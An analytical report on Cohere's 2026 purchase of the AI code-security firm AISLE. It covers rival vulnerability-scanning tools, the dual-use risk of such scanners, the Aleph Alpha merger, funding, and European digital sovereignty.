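The largest AI companies had already entered the market. On 20 February 2026, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security to its Enterprise and Team customers. The tool scans code and suggests patches for people to review.

Investors took the threat to security companies seriously. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that shares in JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, fell nearly 25% that day. CrowdStrike and Zscaler, two large security companies, each lost around 11% on the next trading day. These falls reflect investors' fears and don't measure how good the tool was. But AISLE faced the same threat, and joining a company that makes its own models was one way to respond.

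In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* described the project as a way to give maintainers advanced AI. Not every selected project got access; curl, for example, did not.

Anthropic has since widened the terms of access. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it invited cybersecurity organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards on cybersecurity.

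| Company | Offer to defenders | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code Security | Enterprise and Team customers, in a limited preview (February 2026) |
| Anthropic | Mythos | Selected organisations (April 2026), then approved applicants (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that enrol |
| OpenAI | Codex Security | Testers in a private beta, under the name Aardvark (October 2025); curl's developers were using it by June 2026 |
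| Google | CodeMender | Open-source projects, which received patches from Google's researchers (October 2025) |
| Cohere | AISLE's Snapshot | Customers who pay a flat fee for an audit on their own network |

Several of these terms date from a product's launch and may have changed. The main difference is where the model runs. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let customers install their leading models on their own computers, so a customer has to send code to a cloud service. AISLE has an advantage with organisations that can't send their code to one.

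Google is a more difficult competitor for Cohere. Since 2025, it has sold its Gemini models for air-gapped networks through Google Distributed Cloud. A customer could build a vulnerability audit on top of that product, although it is not one itself. Cohere can still argue that a government outside the United States might prefer a supplier that isn't American.

### Are Cohere's models good enough?

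No known published test measures how well a Cohere model finds vulnerabilities. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the tests by Semgrep, Vidoc and Snyk suggest the choice of model matters for finding subtle flaws. If AISLE switched to a weaker model to please its new owner, its results could get worse.

Cohere's models may be attractive mainly because of where they come from. Fortune (2026) named Cohere and the French company Mistral among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Gomez has argued that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers. A defence ministry that refuses Chinese models and can't use American cloud services has few other options, and it might accept a somewhat weaker model it can control.

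AISLE may also depend on Cohere's competitors. It used Anthropic's models, among others, in its first year, and Anthropic's customer story shows that cubic has used Claude too. Neither AISLE nor cubic has announced that it will move to Cohere's models.

Using several model suppliers is sensible, but AISLE's record of more than 500 CVEs may depend partly on models that can't run on an air-gapped network. That casts doubt on its promise that Snapshot can run on such a network with "no compromise on capability". AISLE could settle the question by running its full system and an air-gapped Snapshot on the same code and publishing both results, but it has not published such a comparison.

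### Could the tools help attackers?

Any tool that finds unknown flaws is useful both to defenders, who fix them, and to attackers, who use them before somebody else does. One of the features that AISLE announced in October, proof that a flaw is exploitable, makes this problem worse. Such proof helps a busy security team decide what to fix first, but it also saves an attacker some of the work needed to exploit the flaw.

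Privacy makes misuse harder to detect. A company that runs a model in its own cloud can watch for suspicious requests and close an account. If Cohere installs a scanner on a customer's air-gapped network, it can't see whose software the customer is scanning. An intelligence agency, for example, might keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. AISLE's disclosure policy covers flaws that its own researchers find, but neither company is known to have published a rule for flaws that a customer finds in other people's software.

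Snapshot's design limits the risk somewhat, because AISLE's staff help to set it up and the software is removed at the end. A permanent installation would not have that safeguard. Cohere can also choose its customers, and no one is known to have used AISLE's commercial product in an attack.

Withholding the product would give only limited protection, because attackers can already download nano-analyzer, a basic AI scanner. The added danger from AISLE's system depends on how much better it is than that scanner, and AISLE has published little evidence that would let outsiders measure the difference.

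### What has Cohere Cyber released?

Cohere Cyber had no known new product by early December 2026, which is not surprising less than four weeks after the closing. On 1 December, the only item in AISLE's newsroom newer than its curl announcement of 14 October was the notice of the closing.

For now, Cohere Cyber sells what AISLE was already selling: Snapshot, the full platform and the features AISLE added in October. Those features include the package firewall, proof of exploitability, proofs of memory safety and a connector that lets AI agents use AISLE's tools. Cohere Cyber also took over continuing work for ENISA. AISLE had finished reviewing the code of the agency's reporting platform for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in September and said continuous checks would follow.

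## How does the purchase fit the Aleph Alpha merger and Cohere's growth in Europe?

AISLE was one of four companies that Cohere bought or agreed to merge with in 2026, all with offices in Europe. The largest was the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and that merger was probably still unfinished in early December. AISLE gives the planned Canadian-German company a security business and a base in Prague. It does less to support Cohere's claim to offer Europe "sovereign" AI, because that depends mostly on where customers run the software and who controls the supplier.

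### From plan to agreement

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a planned merger in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with the Canadian and German digital ministers present. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, so The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* treated the deal as effectively an acquisition. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported that the combined company would keep the Cohere name, with Gomez as chief executive.

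Reports differed at first on where the merged company would have its headquarters. Hemmadi wrote that it would be in Canada (2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*). Three days later, the analyst Nick Patience described two headquarters (Patience, 2026, *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*).

On 16 September, Gomez announced at a conference in Montréal that the companies had agreed terms. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the headquarters would be in Toronto and Berlin, while Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office would become a research centre. Aleph Alpha leaders Ilhan Scheer and Samuel Weinbach would become chief operating officer and chief research officer, respectively. Cohere expected to have more than 1,000 employees after the merger.

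The April merger plan needed approval from shareholders and regulators, according to the blog Underside's summary of the announcement. In September, regulatory approvals were still outstanding, and the companies expected to close the merger by the end of the year. Riehl did not name the regulators. Germany can review, on security grounds, takeovers of German companies by non-EU buyers such as Cohere. A refusal seems unlikely because the German government has backed the merger and plans to be a customer.

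### Had the merger closed by December?

The merger with Aleph Alpha had probably not closed by 13 November. Cohere called it "completed" that day and Scott called it nearly finished, but neither statement is strong evidence. Cohere's post linked Aleph Alpha's name to its earlier article about signing the agreement, not to a notice of closing. Scott linked the phrase "in the final stages" to Riehl's September report, so he may not have had newer information.

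The lack of a closing announcement is better evidence. None is known from before early December, although Cohere publicised both the merger plan and the agreement, and announced the completion of the much smaller AISLE deal. Cohere would have little reason to finish a merger worth about $20 billion and backed by two governments without announcing it. It may have used "completed" to mean "signed".

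If so, AISLE became part of Cohere before Aleph Alpha did, although Cohere announced the AISLE deal nearly six months later.

| Company | Main locations | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg and Berlin | Government and industrial customers, AI researchers | Agreement announced 16 September, no known closing |
| Reliant AI | Montréal and Berlin | AI tools for drug research | Bought in May |
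| AISLE | San Francisco and Prague | Tools for finding and fixing software flaws | Closed, announced 10 November |
| cubic | London | AI code review | Completion announced 13 November |

Cohere acquired Reliant AI between the April plan and the September agreement. The deal expanded Cohere's work in drug research and healthcare more than in sovereign AI, but it gave Cohere a team in Berlin before the merger was ready to close.

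### What Aleph Alpha and AISLE bring

Aleph Alpha brings little revenue to the merger. It took in less than €1 million in 2023, while Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached $240 million in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The figures are for different years and measures, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Aleph Alpha had also fallen behind in making models. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reported that the company had dropped out of the race to build large language models and parted with its founder, Jonas Andrulis. In early October, however, it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry (dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

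Aleph Alpha's main assets are probably its customers and its standing in Germany. The companies stressed its long-standing customer relationships in their April release, which Channel Post MEA reposted as *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions*. The German government is also due to become an "anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer that gives others confidence. That may be more valuable than another model to Cohere, a Canadian company trying to sell to German ministries.

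AISLE could sell to the same customers. A ministry that runs Cohere's models on its own servers might also want AISLE to audit the software around them, and Aleph Alpha's sales staff may already know whom to ask. This plan is plausible, but the companies are not known to have announced a joint product or a customer that uses both companies' products.

The purchase would also make Prague Cohere's centre for security work, while Berlin would have a headquarters and Heidelberg a research centre. In October, Cohere presented the AISLE deal as part of its "continued investment in Europe", after its deals with Reliant AI and Aleph Alpha. AISLE's staff of about 50 would make up around 5% of the combined workforce, so Prague will be a small site unless Cohere hires there.

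### Who is paying for the expansion?

The first large commitment came from Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl and holds shares in Aleph Alpha. In April, it promised €500 million (about $600 million) and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round, the Series E. SiliconANGLE quoted the term "structured financing commitment" for this money. That can cover loans or shares with special rights as well as ordinary shares, so the amount alone does not determine the size of Schwarz's stake in Cohere.

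Schwarz will also be a supplier, since the combined company plans to offer its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service. CFi.CN reported that Schwarz was building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Some of the money Schwarz invests may therefore return to it as payment for computing.

On 29 October, Cohere announced the "initial close" of its Series E, in which it aimed to raise up to C$7 billion. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cohere would not disclose how much investors had committed, although its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". The new investors were Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

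Cohere reported a valuation of C$35.7 billion that day, and Bloomberg reported one of US$20.5 billion. The figures are consistent because Bloomberg left out the new money. Subtracting the full C$7 billion from Cohere's figure leaves C$28.7 billion, or about US$20.4 billion at late October exchange rates.

The Canadian government is investing up to C$1.6 billion in the round, about US$1.14 billion (Chang, 2026, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*). Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment in Montréal on the first day of a summit between Canada and the EU, and said it was being made on a "commercial basis" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The government is buying shares rather than giving a grant, and will own about 4.5% of Cohere if it invests the full amount in ordinary shares at the company's valuation.

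The conditions are in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
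- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports, so it could presumably hold back later payments if Cohere falls short. MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives larger numbers for Cohere's own pledge. The two job figures may well overlap, since the government's is a minimum and covers only technical jobs.

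None of these conditions concerns AISLE or Europe. Cohere's promise to Prague is much vaguer, and no investor is known to be checking whether Cohere keeps it. If money gets tight, Cohere will find it easier to cut back in Prague than in Canada.

It is also unclear whether the round helped pay for AISLE, because neither company has said how Cohere funded the purchase. The round's first close came 12 days before AISLE announced that its sale was complete.

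### Why do European buyers want suppliers outside the US and China?

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an American company's AI service that runs in a Frankfurt data centre. The patient records stay in the EU, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can still require the company to hand over any that it controls. A Chinese supplier raises a similar problem, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

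The hospital might also lose the service if its supplier raised prices or withdrew a model, or if a foreign government restricted exports. Aleph Alpha appealed to both worries in April, when it said its customers were unwilling to leave control of their AI to "a single provider or jurisdiction" (Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, 2026).

Governments have similar concerns. Fortune described a group of "middle powers", including Canada, France, Germany and Japan, that want alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger ten weeks later.

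Demand for sovereign AI is harder to measure than political interest in it. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey projection that sovereign AI needs will account for nearly $600 billion of an AI services market worth more than $1 trillion a year. Schwarz Digits, Schwarz's technology arm, has an obvious interest in a high estimate. The total also depends on what counts as sovereign, and ITPro published *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* alongside news of a study that found few organisations fully understood the term.

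### AISLE and the Cyber Resilience Act

AISLE reviewed the code behind ENISA's reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of products that contain software or connect to a network. This gave it a European credential that Cohere could not easily have built for itself.

The law requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using. Under the law as adopted, this duty began on 11 September 2026. For example, if a smart thermostat maker learns on Monday morning that burglars are using a flaw to see when people are away, it must send an early warning by Tuesday morning, a fuller notification by Thursday morning, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company files all three reports through ENISA's platform, which passes them to ENISA and a national response team.

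The platform is an attractive target because some of the flaws reported to it will not have a fix yet, so a thief who broke in could get a list of attacks that work. ENISA's decision to let AISLE examine the code is therefore a sign of trust, and probably a useful reference when Cohere Cyber approaches other public bodies. AISLE has not published its findings, so the work is little evidence of how good its tool is.

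The review also took place before Cohere owned AISLE. ENISA accepted AISLE, which has an office in San Francisco, so an American connection does not seem to have ruled it out. The continuous checks AISLE has promised would now come from a Canadian-owned business.

The law may also bring in customers. Most of its remaining requirements apply from December 2027, including a duty to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. Thousands of manufacturers will need a way to do that, although they can choose from many tools besides AISLE's.

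### How sovereign is the combined company?

Cohere's claim is strongest when the customer runs the software entirely on its own systems. If the Lyon hospital installs a model on an air-gapped network there, Cohere has no patient records to hand over to any government. The hospital can also keep using the software if Cohere is sold or goes out of business. With this arrangement, the supplier's nationality matters much less, and that would also be true if the supplier were American.

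A security scanner becomes less useful without updated models, so a customer that can keep its old copy still depends on the supplier. AISLE's staff help set up a Snapshot audit, and anyone who sees the results learns where the customer's software is weak. A European defence ministry would want to know which country those staff work in and which courts could order them to disclose what they learned.

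STACKIT is a middle option. Data would be stored in a German company's cloud, beyond the direct reach of an American provider, but the customer would have to trust Schwarz and Cohere to run the service properly.

Canada's conditions keep Cohere's legal home in Canada, so the Berlin headquarters does not make the parent an EU company. Canada is a close ally of most EU countries, but it also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Cohere's shareholders include Nvidia, an American company, and Prosperity7, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. Small stakes do not normally let investors read customers' data or direct the company, so these shareholders are a weaker objection than which laws apply to Cohere.

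In September, Cohere promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Their value depends on who can enforce them. Giving Germany the right to block a sale to an American company, for instance, would protect customers far better than a policy that Cohere's board could change.

The chips are the hardest dependency to remove. Schwarz's data centre will probably use American-designed chips, since Nvidia dominates the market. They would keep working if relations with Washington broke down, but Schwarz could struggle to replace them or buy more. Mistral, Cohere's French rival, has much the same problem.

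AISLE adds a less obvious dependency on the makers of the open models it uses on disconnected networks. It has not disclosed who they are. If they are American or Chinese, they could stop releasing new versions, though they cannot take back copies that customers already have. A ministry that bans Chinese models would also need to ask AISLE which models the scanner uses before installing it.

Support for the merger in Europe has come mainly from parties with a stake in it. Schwarz is an investor and supplier, and the German government is a prospective customer. Their support still means something, since both are putting money behind the merger. Patience, who has no such stake, found the reasoning plausible but warned that success would take more than political goodwill. ITPro also warned that sovereign AI can raise costs, narrow the choice of models and create new dependencies. The last criticism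 applies to Cohere, because a customer that moves from an American cloud to Cohere's models on Schwarz's servers still depends on outside suppliers.

Buyers who want an EU supplier can choose Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion (C$33.7 billion), close to Cohere's. Germany is also supporting Mistral. The German digital ministry, BMDS, has set out a partnership between France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP, with a binding agreement planned for mid-2026. The partnership is open to "additional European providers". If Cohere wanted to join, it could cite its Berlin headquarters, Aleph Alpha's researchers and AISLE's engineers in Prague, but France and Germany would have to decide whether a company incorporated in Canada counts as European.
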